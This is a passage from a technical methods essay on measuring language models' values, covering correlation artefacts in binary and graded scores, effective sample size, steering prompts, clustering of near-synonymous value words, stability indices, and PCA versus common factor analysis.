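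With ValueLex's 197 terms the figure would be only −0.005. But if models nearly always chose from the same ten terms, those ten would correlate at about −0.11 simply because each term chosen leaves less room for the others. None of the 15 ValueLex prompts specifies a number of words, and the sample answers that Biedma and colleagues print range from three words to nine. Varying lengths raise the correlations, since a long list is more likely to contain any given word. If half the responses list 3 of the 20 words and half list 9, unrelated words correlate at about +0.06. Correlations between presence marks rise in the same way when some conversations are much longer than others.

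Rare values cause a different problem. Suppose one value appears in 5% of texts and another in 50%. The strongest possible link between them is that every text with the rare value also has the common one, and even then most texts with the common value lack the rare one. For two values with frequencies $p_1 < p_2$, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}},$$

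which here is 0.23. In the conversations that Huang and colleagues studied, "helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% and "accuracy" in 5.3%, so their correlation could not exceed 0.43. None of the many values below 0.04% could correlate with "helpfulness" above 0.04.

When values are scored only as present or absent in each text, opposition between rare values barely shows in the correlations. Two values that each appear in 5% of texts, but never in the same one, correlate at only −0.05. So a taxonomy built from these scores may contain no opposed values simply because most of its values are rare. A factor may also group values that have little in common except their frequency, because only values of similar frequency can correlate strongly.

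Huang and colleagues used adjusted residuals to allow for unequal frequencies. These help identify associations too large to be due to chance, but they don't remove the ceiling, because an adjusted residual divided by the square root of the number of entries in the table equals the correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros. Correlations designed for binary data are one way round the ceiling.

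Graded scores can also distort correlations, because some respondents rate everything highly. Suppose two values truly correlate at −0.2 across models, and each observed score is the true score plus the model's general tendency to agree, which varies across models as much as the values do. The observed correlation is then (−0.2 + 1)/2 = +0.4, so a mild negative correlation appears as a stronger positive one.

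Ye, Xie and colleagues measured the same 17 models in three ways and found different correlations between values. A standard questionnaire and ValueBench, which turns questionnaire items into requests for advice, both gave almost entirely positive correlations among Schwartz's ten values. Graded scoring of free text gave positive correlations between neighbours on Schwartz's circle and negative ones between distant values. The researchers also compared four pairs of values from different theories that should correlate positively, such as individualism and self-direction. The average correlation within these pairs was 0.21 using the questionnaire, −0.01 using ValueBench and 0.57 using graded scoring.

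Since only the measuring instrument changed, the experiment is good evidence that the instrument shapes the structure, but weaker evidence that the structure from graded scoring is the right one. With 17 independent models, a correlation of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.82. In one of the four pairs (concern for others and benevolence), ValueBench gave the higher correlation, 0.79 against 0.38. Ye, Xie and colleagues themselves suggest that the scoring model learned in training which values usually go together, which would make its scores look more coherent.

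The usual remedy for a general tendency to agree is centring, which means subtracting each respondent's average from all its scores. When Ye, Xie and colleagues centred the questionnaire and ValueBench scores, the correlations still didn't fit the circle. Centring also creates some of the opposition between values, because it forces each row to sum to zero, much as a fixed-length list forces each row to the same total. Ten unrelated values of equal variance, for example, would have correlations of −1/9 after centring.

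### Do values on the same list belong together?

Ye and colleagues doubted that values are correlated just because a model lists them together, and they tested this on the ValueLex data. They used an embedding model to assign each ValueLex word to the most similar of Schwartz's ten values, then calculated how often the ten occurred together. If values listed together were also held together, neighbours on Schwartz's circle should have shared lists more often than opposites. Apart from the two self-enhancement values, achievement and power, the results mostly contradicted this pattern.

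The test shows that co-occurrence in lists does not reproduce the structure that psychologists find in people's ratings. This is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret ValueLex's dimensions in the same way as human ones, but it doesn't show that the ValueLex correlations are wrong, because models need not share the human structure. Biedma and colleagues claimed from the start that models have a value system unlike ours, so they would expect a mismatch with Schwartz. Treating the mismatch as a flaw is also awkward for Ye and colleagues, who built their own system because they thought Schwartz's might not suit language models.

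The mapping of words to Schwartz values adds some doubt. In a separate check, Ye and colleagues found that no word in the ValueLex lexicon was similar enough to achievement, self-direction or hedonism to count as a match. If they nevertheless assigned every word to its nearest Schwartz value, any words under those three values were poor matches, and achievement belongs to the only pair that fitted the theory. Co-occurrence counts also can't be negative, so the data could show that opposing values rarely occur together, but not that a model which favours one tends to reject the other.

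For a better test, researchers could leave Schwartz out, collect lists and graded scores from the same respondents, and check whether values that appear in the same lists also receive high scores together. If they don't, at least one of the methods is not measuring what its users think it measures, whatever structure models have.

### How many respondents are there really?

The other choice that shapes the correlations is what counts as a row. GPLA has 693 rows, but they come from 33 models under 21 prompts each, and rows from one model resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this resemblance as the share of a score's total variance that lies between models. For $N$ rows in groups of $m$, the number of independent rows that would carry the same information about an average is

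$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If the intraclass correlation $\rho$ were 0.5, for example, the 693 rows would be equivalent to 693/(1 + 20 × 0.5) = 63 independent rows. They would be equivalent to 693 if $\rho$ were 0, and to only 33 if $\rho$ were 1, since every row from a model would then repeat the others.

Even 33 may overstate the number of independent observations, because seven of the models are different sizes of Qwen1.5 and five are versions of GPT, so the models aren't independent of each other either. Every model also received the same 21 prompts, so rows with the same prompt will be alike even when they come from unrelated models.

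The effect on published margins of error can be large. Ye and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.722 for their Rationality factor, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.686 to 0.754. Alpha measures how consistently the values in a factor rise and fall together, and 0.7 is the usual minimum for considering a factor reliable. The standard formula gives that interval for four values and 693 independent rows. With 63 rows, the interval would run from roughly 0.6 to 0.8, which is too wide to show whether the factor meets the minimum.

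Resampling doesn't help, because it adds no new information about how models differ. To test fit, Ye and colleagues built their system from half of the data. They enlarged that half by bootstrapping, which draws repeatedly from the existing rows, to meet the rule of thumb of at least five data points per variable.

Repeated measurement is likely to remain common because it is much easier than finding new models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gave 242 questionnaire items to 106 models in a range of contexts and computed ten Schwartz scores for each model in each context. The number of models limits any claim about how models differ, and this study had more than three times as many as GPLA.

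### One correlation between models, another within them

The formula for effective sample size applies to an average. Repeated rows cause a further problem for correlations, because two values can be positively correlated across models but negatively correlated within each one. In this invented example, three models answer under three prompts, and each cell gives an accuracy score followed by a warmth score.

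| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for precision | Prompt asking for kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| B | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 4, 6 |
| C | 8, 8 | 9, 7 | 7, 9 |

Model C is both more accurate and warmer than model A, perhaps because it is larger. Across the three models' averages, accuracy and warmth correlate at +1. Within any one model, a prompt that raises accuracy lowers warmth by the same amount, so the correlation is −1. An analyst who pools the nine rows gets +0.80 and might conclude that the two values belong to one factor, even though asking model B to be warmer makes its answers less accurate.

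Both correlations are real. Someone choosing between models needs the correlation between models, while someone writing instructions for a model they already have needs the correlation within that model. The pooled correlation mixes the two in proportions that depend on how different the models are and how strong the prompts are. With three similar models, the pooled correlation would have been negative. GPLA's factors come from pooled rows, so a loading could reflect either kind of correlation.

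Multilevel factor analysis keeps the two apart. It splits each score into the model's average and the row's departure from that average, which splits the table of covariances (correlations before standardising) into two parts. With standardised, uncorrelated factors, each part gets its own loadings:

$$\mathbf{\Sigma} = \underbrace{\mathbf{\Lambda}_B\mathbf{\Lambda}_B^{T} + \mathbf{\Theta}_B}_{\text{between models}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{\Lambda}_W\mathbf{\Lambda}_W^{T} + \mathbf{\Theta}_W}_{\text{within models}}.$$

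The $\mathbf{\Theta}$ terms contain the variance that the factors do not explain. The two sets of loadings may differ in number, sign and which values they group. In the example, accuracy and warmth would load with the same sign between models and opposite signs within them.

Estimating the between-model part requires many models. The averages of 33 models can vary in at most 32 independent directions, far too few to determine the relations among 123 values. With GPLA's data, an analyst could estimate the within-model part fairly well but would need a much shorter list of values to say much about differences between models. *Do LLMs Have Values?*, with ten scores and 106 models, suits this kind of analysis much better. A full analysis of GPLA would also need a third part for the prompts, because different models answer the same ones.

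### Telling a model what to value

Most of the variation within GPLA's models was deliberate. Of the 21 prompts, 20 were value-anchoring and the other was the ordinary "You are a helpful assistant", so only 33 of the 693 rows come from unsteered models.

Steering is useful because a column of scores that never varies can't correlate with any other. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) designed the value-anchoring prompts in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* and gave six models a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values, 300 times for each kind of prompt. With the plain instructions, the models either gave nearly identical answers every time or contradicted themselves on questions about the same value. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 didn't solve this. Ye and colleagues draw the same lesson for ValueLex, whose respondents differed only in model and sampling settings.

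Rozen and colleagues then added a stated value ("Answer as a person that is…"), random demographic details, a short persona that the model had written, or a title and surname to the prompt. For each kind of prompt, they mapped the values, placing highly correlated ones close together, and measured the map's distance from the human map, with zero being a perfect match. These are some of the results at a temperature of 0.7.

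| Model | Plain | Value anchor | Demographic | Persona | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Value anchors gave the most human-like structure overall, and Rozen and colleagues looked into why. A model told to prize one value also scored neighbouring values on the circle highly and values on the far side low. Averaged over the anchors, the scores roughly followed a sine wave around the circle in every model except Gemma 2 9B.

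This is enough to create the circle. If the anchors are evenly spaced and the scores follow the wave exactly, two values separated by an angle $\theta$ correlate at $\cos\theta$. Neighboring values correlate strongly, values a quarter of the circle apart don't correlate, and opposite values correlate at −1. A principal component analysis would then find exactly two components, no matter how the model behaves without an anchor.

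Ye and colleagues deny that the prompts bias their results. They argue that telling a model to favour power doesn't determine how power relates to self-direction, that users often assign roles to chatbots, and that research commonly builds on established theories. They add that their five factors correlate only weakly to moderately with Schwartz's values, so the anchors can't have reproduced his system.

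The instructions differ from row to row, so the differences become part of the variance being analysed. The first argument would hold if every row received the same instruction, because adding a constant to a column doesn't change its correlations. But suppose steering accounts for 80% of the variance in each of two values, which correlate at 0.8 under steering and at −0.2 otherwise. The pooled correlation is then 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, which barely reflects the unsteered relationship.

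Ye and colleagues' empirical argument doesn't fit their own figures well. Risk-Taking correlates at −0.78 with security and −0.72 with conformity, and Self-Competence correlates at 0.66 with achievement. Elsewhere in the paper, they call some of the correlations strong. Rationality is the best candidate for a factor that the anchors did not supply, since its highest correlation with any Schwartz value is 0.47.

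The experiment by Rozen and colleagues is better evidence that the structure can't come entirely from the list of anchors. Each anchor names only one value, and the model supplies the other scores itself. In some models, prompts that name no value at all worked about as well. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.12 with names alone and 0.11 with anchors, and demographic details did slightly better than anchors for Gemma 2 27B. But names worked much worse than anchors for Gemini Pro, which scored 0.57 with names and 0.11 with anchors. In every case the model was also portraying a person, so the correlations may describe what a model has learned about people rather than how its own answers vary.

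Whether portrayed values can stand in for unprompted ones depends partly on what happens inside the model. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) sorted neurons by whether they are involved when a model expresses a value unprompted, when a prompt tells it to, or both. One neuron involved in both responds to advice about safety and caution, but others are involved in only one. This overlap makes some resemblance between prompted and unprompted values likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the same values correlate in both.

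Researchers could measure how much the anchors matter by repeating GPLA with prompts that vary the user's situation instead of the model's values. If "boldness" and "adventure" still correlated when the prompts asked for neither, Risk-Taking would reflect more than models' ability to play a role on request.

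## How should near-synonyms be grouped, and are the groups stable?

"Boldness" and "adventure" would probably correlate even if no prompt asked for either, because the words overlap in meaning and a labeller who scores a reply high on one will usually score it high on the other. This overlap can produce a factor by itself.

Suppose a list contains 20 descriptors. "Accuracy", "precision" and "correctness" correlate at 0.8 with one another and at zero with everything else, and the other 17 are unrelated. A principal component analysis then finds one large component, with an eigenvalue of

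$$1 + 2 \times 0.8 = 2.6,$$

whereas an unrelated descriptor has an eigenvalue of 1. The three words each load at 0.93 on this component, and their Cronbach's alpha is 0.92, far above the usual minimum of 0.7. By these statistics it is an excellent factor, but it consists of one idea worded three ways.

When $k$ words all correlate with one another at $r$, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is $1 + (k-1)r$. Five different values that correlate at 0.3 reach only 2.2, so a real pattern among them would rank below three synonyms that correlate above 0.6. If the analyst merges the synonyms into one descriptor, their component disappears and the five-value pattern comes first.

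Merging also raises the low limit on how strongly rare values can correlate with other values. If ten near-synonyms each appeared in 0.04% of conversations, and no two appeared in the same one, the merged value would appear in 0.4%. Its highest possible correlation with "helpfulness" would be 0.11, compared with 0.04 for each near-synonym alone.

### From a word list to a table of similarities

The first step is to normalise word forms by putting different spellings and grammatical forms of a word under one entry. Biedma and colleagues print descriptors that include both "empathy" and "empathetic", and both "accessibility" and "accessible", so their 197 terms contained some ideas twice. Programs that strip word endings can merge such pairs, but they can also merge unrelated words. One widely used program reduces both "generous" and "general" to "gener", so someone has to check the results.

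Next, the analyst computes an embedding for each descriptor, either from the word alone or from the word with a definition. If a word has several senses, an embedding of the word alone blends them, and a definition can separate them. For example, in *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that bear on about 31,000 situations, and "discipline" tended to occur with "child well-being" in situations such as spanking. In advice on learning the piano, "discipline" would mean regular practice.

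When descriptors are longer, their measured similarity reflects phrasing as well as meaning. *Value Kaleidoscope* clustered its entries, many of which are phrases such as "duty to protect family". Seven of the ten largest clusters concern duties. The largest, with 177 entries, is about the duty to promote welfare, and a separate cluster of 82 is about well-being. These are nearly the same idea, and the words "duty to", shared by entries in the first cluster, may have helped to separate them. Definitions that all follow one template could distort the similarities in the same way.

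The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Typical scores differ between embedding models, so a similarity of 0.6 may indicate near-synonyms in one model and loosely related words in another. The invented similarities below are for six value words.

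| | precision | rigor | caution | prudence | boldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| precision | | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| rigor | | | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| caution | | | | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| prudence | | | | | 0.70 |

### Cutting the table

Agglomerative clustering starts with each word in its own group and repeatedly joins the two most similar groups. Average linkage defines the similarity of two groups as the average similarity over all pairs of words with one from each group. Here "accuracy" and "precision" join first, at 0.82, followed by "caution" and "prudence" at 0.78. "Boldness" then joins "caution" and "prudence" at 0.71, the average of its similarities to the two words (0.72 and 0.70), and "rigor" joins "accuracy" and "precision" at 0.68. The similarity between the two groups of three is only 0.35.

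The analyst chooses a threshold and ignores every join below it. A cut at 0.75 leaves four groups: "accuracy" with "precision", "caution" with "prudence", "rigor" alone, and "boldness" alone. A cut at 0.65 leaves two groups, one of which contains both "caution" and "boldness". No threshold puts "rigor" with "accuracy" while keeping "boldness" away from "caution", because the opposites join first.

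Agglomerative clustering makes the best available merge at each step and never undoes one, so an early mistake stays in the final groups. The result also depends on the linkage rule. Single linkage, which compares two groups only by their most similar pair of terms, can form chains. For example, if "honesty" is close to "transparency", "transparency" to "openness", and "openness" to "tolerance", all four can end up in one group even though honesty and tolerance have little in common.

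K-means minimises the total squared distance between the words and the centres of their groups,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}_j \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the embedding of word $i$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_j$ is the centre of group $C_j$. If every embedding has length 1, the squared distance between two words is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so both measures order pairs in the same way. The analyst must choose the number of groups $k$ beforehand, and every word has to go somewhere. "Patriotism" will join some group even if nothing on the list resembles it. K-means also tends to divide a large, spread-out group and to combine small ones, which suits value words poorly because some ideas have dozens of names and others have one. Different starting centres can lead to different groups.

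Density-based clustering builds groups from regions where many words lie close together and leaves isolated words ungrouped. It requires a minimum number of neighbours rather than a preset number of groups. With a minimum group size of three, "thrift" and "frugality" count as noise if no third word is near them. Words for being correct and thorough are likely to lie much closer together than words for spiritual or political ideals, so a single density setting may either merge the first kind or discard the second. Discarding isolated words is a particular problem in a search for values peculiar to models, because words for those values are the most likely to lack synonyms.

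Agglomerative clustering with a strict threshold is usually the safest of these methods for merging near-synonyms, because it can leave a word ungrouped and the analyst can inspect each merge. K-means is suited to dividing a long list into a fixed number of broad headings.

### Opposites, senses and names

Opposites can lie close together in embedding space because people use them in the same contexts. Advice about investing, for example, may recommend either caution or boldness. Among the situations in *Value Kaleidoscope*, one cluster of 77 is about killing or saving mosquitoes, so its members share a subject but differ on what to do about it.

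Merging two opposites before a factor analysis can remove the contrast that a factor depends on. In the five-factor system of Ye and colleagues, "change" loads at 0.730 on Risk-Taking and "stability" at −0.701. If an analyst averaged the two columns, and Risk-Taking accounted for the whole correlation between them, these two stronger descriptors of the factor would cancel out, leaving a merged column that loads at about 0.03. With presence marks, a merged column would record that a reply touched on change or stability, but not which one it favoured.

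Correlations can catch some of these errors, but only when the scores record support or opposition. Opposing values often come up together, as "deterrence" and "rehabilitation" do in *Value Kaleidoscope*, so scores that only mark whether a value is present may correlate positively for opposites. With graded scores for support and opposition, a strong negative correlation is a good reason not to merge two values. Another check is to ask a person or a language model whether someone could praise the same act for both qualities, since few acts are, for example, both cautious and bold in the same respect.

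Word senses cause grouping errors in both directions, merging different values and separating similar ones. Huang and colleagues found that "autonomy" appeared as "team autonomy" at work, "patient autonomy" in healthcare and "learner autonomy" in education. Reducing all of these to "autonomy" produces a more frequent value but hides the difference between letting a patient refuse treatment and letting a pupil work without help.

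"Transparency" may have a similar problem. Biedma and colleagues put it under Integrity, Ye and colleagues report a loading of 0.708 on Social Responsibility, and it helps define two of Anthropic's axes. The studies used different data, which could explain the differences. But the word can also mean open government, showing the steps of a calculation, or admitting uncertainty, and combining all three in one column would make any factor it belongs to harder to interpret.

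A cluster's name introduces another error, because a short name can cover much more or much less than the words under it. The summary of one cluster in *Value Kaleidoscope* mentions respect, equality, fairness, impartiality, kindness and compassion. It is clumsy but informative, and a reader who saw only "respect" would not expect the cluster to include compassion. Factors have the same problem. In GPLA's Rule-Following factor, "realism" has the highest loading of the 15 descriptors, and "rule-following" has the second-lowest, at 0.445. To test a name, researchers can show it to people along with a mixture of words from several groups, and ask them to pick out the words that belong under it. If people choose many wrong words or miss many right ones, the name is misleading.

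### How the four studies merged their words

| Study | Reduction | Method | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biedma and colleagues | 197 terms to six subdimensions | k-means on embeddings | after factor analysis |
| Huang and colleagues | 3,307 values to 266, 26 and 5 groups | k-means and a language model, then editing by hand | no factor analysis |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,183 values to 123 | delete the rarer of two similar values | before scoring |
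| Anthropic | 3,307 values to 339 | grouping by hand | before labelling |

Ye and colleagues took their filter from *Value Kaleidoscope*, in which a model proposes values for a situation and ranks them by relevance. The filter works down the ranking and keeps a value only if it is not too similar to one it has already kept. It tests similarity in two ways, by the word overlap between the two names and by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. GPLA ranks the values by frequency instead of relevance.

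Ye and colleagues describe this setup as validated, but it was validated for a different task. *Value Kaleidoscope* chose the thresholds that made its system's lists most similar to GPT-4's lists for the same situations. Removing the similarity filter lowered the score for matching GPT-4's lists only from 0.51 to 0.49, so the score offers little guidance on where near-synonymy begins.

The filter left some near-synonyms in GPLA, including "timeliness" and "punctuality" under Rule-Following and "equity" and "equality" under Social Responsibility. Neither pair shares a whole word, so the overlap test could not detect them. "Equity" can also mean a share in a company, which may have moved its embedding away from that of "equality". Some people would keep "equity" and "equality" separate, since people in political debates often contrast equal outcomes with equal treatment.

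Leftover near-synonyms matter more for some factors than for others. Social Responsibility has 43 descriptors in the published table. "Unity", "harmony" and "social cohesion" overlap, but the factor also includes "environmental sustainability", "accuracy" and "hope", so synonyms can't account for all of it. Rationality has only four descriptors: "objectivity", "neutrality", "logic" and "evidence-based". If an analyst merged "objectivity" with "neutrality" and "logic" with "evidence-based", only two descriptors would remain, too few to tell a broad factor from a single close pair.

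Using frequency to decide which near-synonyms to delete can also make the result sensitive to small changes in the texts. Suppose "transparency" is similar enough to both "honesty" and "openness" for the filter to remove one of each pair, but "honesty" and "openness" are not similar enough to each other. If "transparency" is the most frequent, the filter keeps it and deletes the other two, leaving one descriptor. If "honesty" is slightly more frequent, the filter keeps "honesty", deletes "transparency" and then keeps "openness", leaving two.

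Huang and colleagues used k-means to help suggest headings, but it did not determine which values belonged under them. At each level, k-means divided the values into neighbourhoods of similar meaning. The procedure then proposed broader headings for each neighbourhood, a language model merged duplicates, and each value went to the heading that suited it best. Finally, the procedure renamed the headings to match their contents, which should reduce misleading names.

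Huang and colleagues also chose the number of top headings in advance, setting it at five, with four levels including the original values. Their formula reduces the number of groups by the same ratio at each step, $(5/3307)^{1/3}$ or about 0.115, which gives targets of roughly 380 and 44 for the two middle levels. The actual numbers were 266 and 26. The language model's merging of duplicates may explain the shortfall, and if so, the middle levels depend heavily on what it treated as a duplicate.

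People grouping values by hand avoid many errors because they easily notice when words are opposites or have different senses. But 3,307 values make almost 5.5 million pairs, too many for anyone to compare. In the list of 339 that Anthropic used, "responsibility", "responsible communication" and "responsible guidance" remained separate, and they are three of the four strongest values at the Caution end of an axis. A labeller who marks one as present will often mark the others too. The axis may well describe a real difference in how Claude responds, but some of its prominence probably comes from counting closely related ideas as three values.

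### Merging before or after the factor analysis

Biedma and colleagues clustered their words only after the factor analysis, so synonyms were still separate when they counted the dimensions. In the example at the start of this section, "accuracy", "precision" and "correctness" would add a dimension of their own, and clustering them later would not change the count. Some of the eigenvalues that set the number of dimensions in ValueLex could have reflected groups of synonyms like this one.

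Clustering after factor analysis also changes what the groups mean. If k-means moves a word from its factor to a group of words with similar meanings, the word's factor loading no longer describes its new group. Biedma and colleagues do not name the embedding model, so other researchers cannot repeat this step exactly.

Merging near-synonyms before factor analysis keeps them from forming their own factors, but it hides mistakes. Once "caution" and "boldness" share a column, no later analysis can separate them. An analyst can avoid this by scoring the original words and merging the columns only in a copy. The analyst can then check in the original columns whether the merged words rose and fell together, and undo a merge that combined opposites. This requires more labelling, and with thousands of rare values the original correlations may be too weak to help.

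### Testing whether the groups come back

A grouping can change for several reasons, and each needs its own test. Rerunning the procedure with different random seeds shows how much the grouping depends on the starting centres of k-means or on variation in a language model's answers. Changing the embedding model shows how much it depends on how one model measures similarity. Leaving out a random fifth of the words shows whether a group depends on which other words are on the list.

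The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings of the same words by looking at pairs. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that both groupings put together, $A$ and $B$ the numbers that each puts together, and $N$ the number of all pairs. The index is

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - AB/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - AB/N}.$$

The term $AB/N$ is the number of shared pairs to expect by chance. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

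Suppose a person sorts the six words from the table into three groups: accuracy, precision and rigor; caution and prudence; and boldness alone. That puts 4 of the 15 pairs together. The cut at 0.65 puts 6 pairs together, including all 4 of the person's. The expected overlap by chance is 6 × 4/15 = 1.6 pairs, and the mean of 4 and 6 is 5, so the index is (4 − 1.6)/(5 − 1.6) = 0.71. The same calculation gives 0.59 for the cut at 0.75. The index between the two cuts is only 0.38, although they come from the same similarities.

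The correction for chance becomes essential with long lists, because raw percentage agreement would make even random groups look nearly perfect. If two people each divided 3,307 values at random into 266 equal groups, they would agree on more than 99% of pairs, since almost every pair would be separated in both groupings.

But the index gives every pair equal weight. The cut at 0.65 scored higher than the cut at 0.75, even though it grouped "boldness" with "caution", while the stricter cut only left "rigor" by itself. Grouping "boldness" with "caution" is a much worse mistake for a later factor analysis, so analysts should read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

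A single score for the whole grouping can also hide one unstable group among many stable ones. The Jaccard score can be calculated for each group separately. It compares two groups by dividing the number of words they share by the number of different words they contain together. For example, "caution, prudence, boldness" and "caution, prudence" share two of three words, so they score 0.67. In a bootstrap test, the analyst draws many random samples of the words, clusters each sample, and finds the group most similar to the original, counting only the words in that sample. By a common rule of thumb, a group is stable if its average score is 0.75 or more and has dissolved if the average is below 0.5. An ordinary bootstrap draws some words more than once, and identical copies always cluster together, so sampling without repeats is better for word lists.

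A group can be stable without making sense. With the table of six words and a cut at 0.65, "caution", "prudence" and "boldness" are grouped together in every possible sample that contains them, so the group has a perfect Jaccard score. Agglomerative clustering also gives the same result every time it runs on the same table, apart from ties. Only a comparison with something outside the embeddings, such as human judgement or the way the values behave in the data, can show that "boldness" doesn't belong.

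To compare an algorithm's groups with human judgement, the analyst should have at least two people sort the words independently, and should measure how well they agree with each other before comparing the algorithm with them. If two careful sorters have an agreement index of only 0.6, an algorithm that agrees with one of them at 0.6 is doing about as well as a person. Showing the sorters short definitions or example replies makes them less likely to disagree merely because they have different senses of a word in mind.

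There is little evidence on whether the groups in the published taxonomies are stable. Biedma and colleagues report no repeated clustering. Ye and colleagues tested their system on a second set of prompts but kept the same 123 values, so the test could not reveal an unstable filter. Huang and colleagues reviewed every cluster by hand, which can catch unclear or inaccurate headings, but a second run could produce different headings that look just as reasonable. They acknowledge that they did not measure agreement among the people who checked the labels. It is therefore unknown how many of the 266 groups would reappear with another seed or embedding model, although testing this would take little effort because the list of values already exists.

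Small changes in the groups may not matter if the factors stay the same. An analyst can check this by repeating the factor analysis with a strict grouping and a loose one, then comparing the loadings with a statistic such as the congruence coefficient. An obvious test for Anthropic's axes is to merge the three "responsibility" values and recalculate. If "harm reduction" and "accommodation" were still at opposite ends, and Opus 4.7 still scored as more cautious than Sonnet 4.6, the extra names would have affected the size of the axis but not its meaning.

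## Which factor model suits value data?

After removing near-synonyms, the analyst must decide how to reduce the table of correlations among the remaining descriptors. Most studies of values use either principal component analysis (PCA) or common factor analysis. Components and common factors differ, although researchers often call both "factors" and the two methods can produce similar groups of words.

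In PCA, a component is a weighted sum of the descriptors. The first component is the sum with the largest variance, using weights whose squares add up to 1. Each later component has the largest variance possible while being uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as descriptors. The full set reproduces the data exactly, and the analyst keeps only the first few components to get a shorter summary. PCA assumes nothing about why the descriptors correlate. A component is like a student's total mark over several exams, which is a useful summary whether or not a single ability explains the marks.

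A common factor is a supposed source of the correlations. The common factor model splits each descriptor's variance into a part that it shares with other descriptors through the factors and a part of its own, which includes labelling errors. For standardised scores, the correlation matrix is then

$$\mathbf{R} = \mathbf{\Lambda}\mathbf{\Phi}\mathbf{\Lambda}^{T} + \mathbf{\Psi},$$

where $\mathbf{\Lambda}$ holds the loadings, $\mathbf{\Phi}$ the correlations among the factors and $\mathbf{\Psi}$ the unique variances. $\mathbf{\Psi}$ has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, which is a strong assumption: among respondents with the same factor scores, no two descriptors may correlate. It fails if, for example, a labeller keeps confusing "prudence" with "caution".

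### One table, two methods

Suppose "warmth" and "encouragement" correlate at 0.6, "rigor" and "accuracy" also correlate at 0.6, and every correlation across the two pairs is 0.1.

If all four words have a weight of ½, their weighted sum has a variance of 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.8, which is the largest eigenvalue. Weights of ½ for the first pair and −½ for the second give the second-largest eigenvalue, 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.4. The other two components contrast the words within a pair, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A loading is a weight multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue, so every word loads at 0.67 on the first component and at 0.59 or −0.59 on the second.

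The common factor model replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the table with the share of each word's variance that is shared with the other words. Four words are too few to determine two exploratory factors without a further assumption, so this example assumes that the two words in each pair load equally on one factor. Their correlation of 0.6 is then the square of that loading, which means 60% of each word's variance is shared and 40% is its own. With 0.6 on the diagonal, the eigenvalues become 1.4, 1.0, 0 and 0, and two factors account for all the shared variance.

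| Solution | Warmth, encouragement | Rigor, accuracy | Correlation of the two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, unrotated | 0.67 and 0.59 | 0.67 and −0.59 | 0 |
| PCA, rotated | 0.89 and 0.06 | 0.06 and 0.89 | 0 |
| Common factors, rotated, uncorrelated | 0.77 and 0.06 | 0.06 and 0.77 | 0 |
| Common factors, rotated, correlated | 0.775 and 0 | 0 and 0.775 | 0.17 |

The PCA loadings are higher because PCA keeps the ones on the diagonal of the correlation matrix, so the components include some of each word's unique variance, including error. The two components imply a correlation of 0.89² + 0.06² = 0.80 between "warmth" and "encouragement", but the observed correlation is 0.6. Either pair of common factors gives 0.6.

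The size of the gap depends on how many words a group contains and how strongly they correlate. If $k$ words correlate with one another at $r$ and with nothing else, their loadings are

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}\ \text{ in PCA}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{r}\ \text{ in the common factor model.}$$

Twenty words that all correlate at 0.6 load at 0.79 under PCA and 0.77 under the common factor model, a negligible difference. But four words that correlate at only 0.15 load at 0.60 under PCA and 0.39 under the common factor model, so the choice of model can determine whether a word stays in the taxonomy. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models how well 240 statements about chatbot behaviour described them, and kept a statement only if it loaded at 0.40 or more on one factor and below 0.30 on the others.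 The four weakly correlated words would easily pass the 0.40 cutoff under PCA and narrowly miss it under the common factor model.

### Schwartz against components

Researchers on human values have argued over this choice. De Raad and colleagues used component analysis in their 2016 comparison of Dutch, Austrian and Spanish value words, including a version that looks for components shared by several countries. Schwartz objected in 2017 that components are hard to interpret because each is an index whose ingredients may measure rather different things. For example, one facet of the shared component "status and prestige" grouped "aesthetics" with "consumption" and "sexuality". Schwartz also pointed out that the facets of each component loaded to some extent on all four of the others.

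Schwartz is right about what a component is, but common factor analysis would not have removed the overlap. His own theory predicts the overlap, because if values lie on a circle, most fall between any two axes that an analyst draws through it and load on both. He suggested building scores from the strongest facet of each component, which would be closer to the logic of factor analysis, but acknowledged that this would lose much of each country's specific vocabulary.

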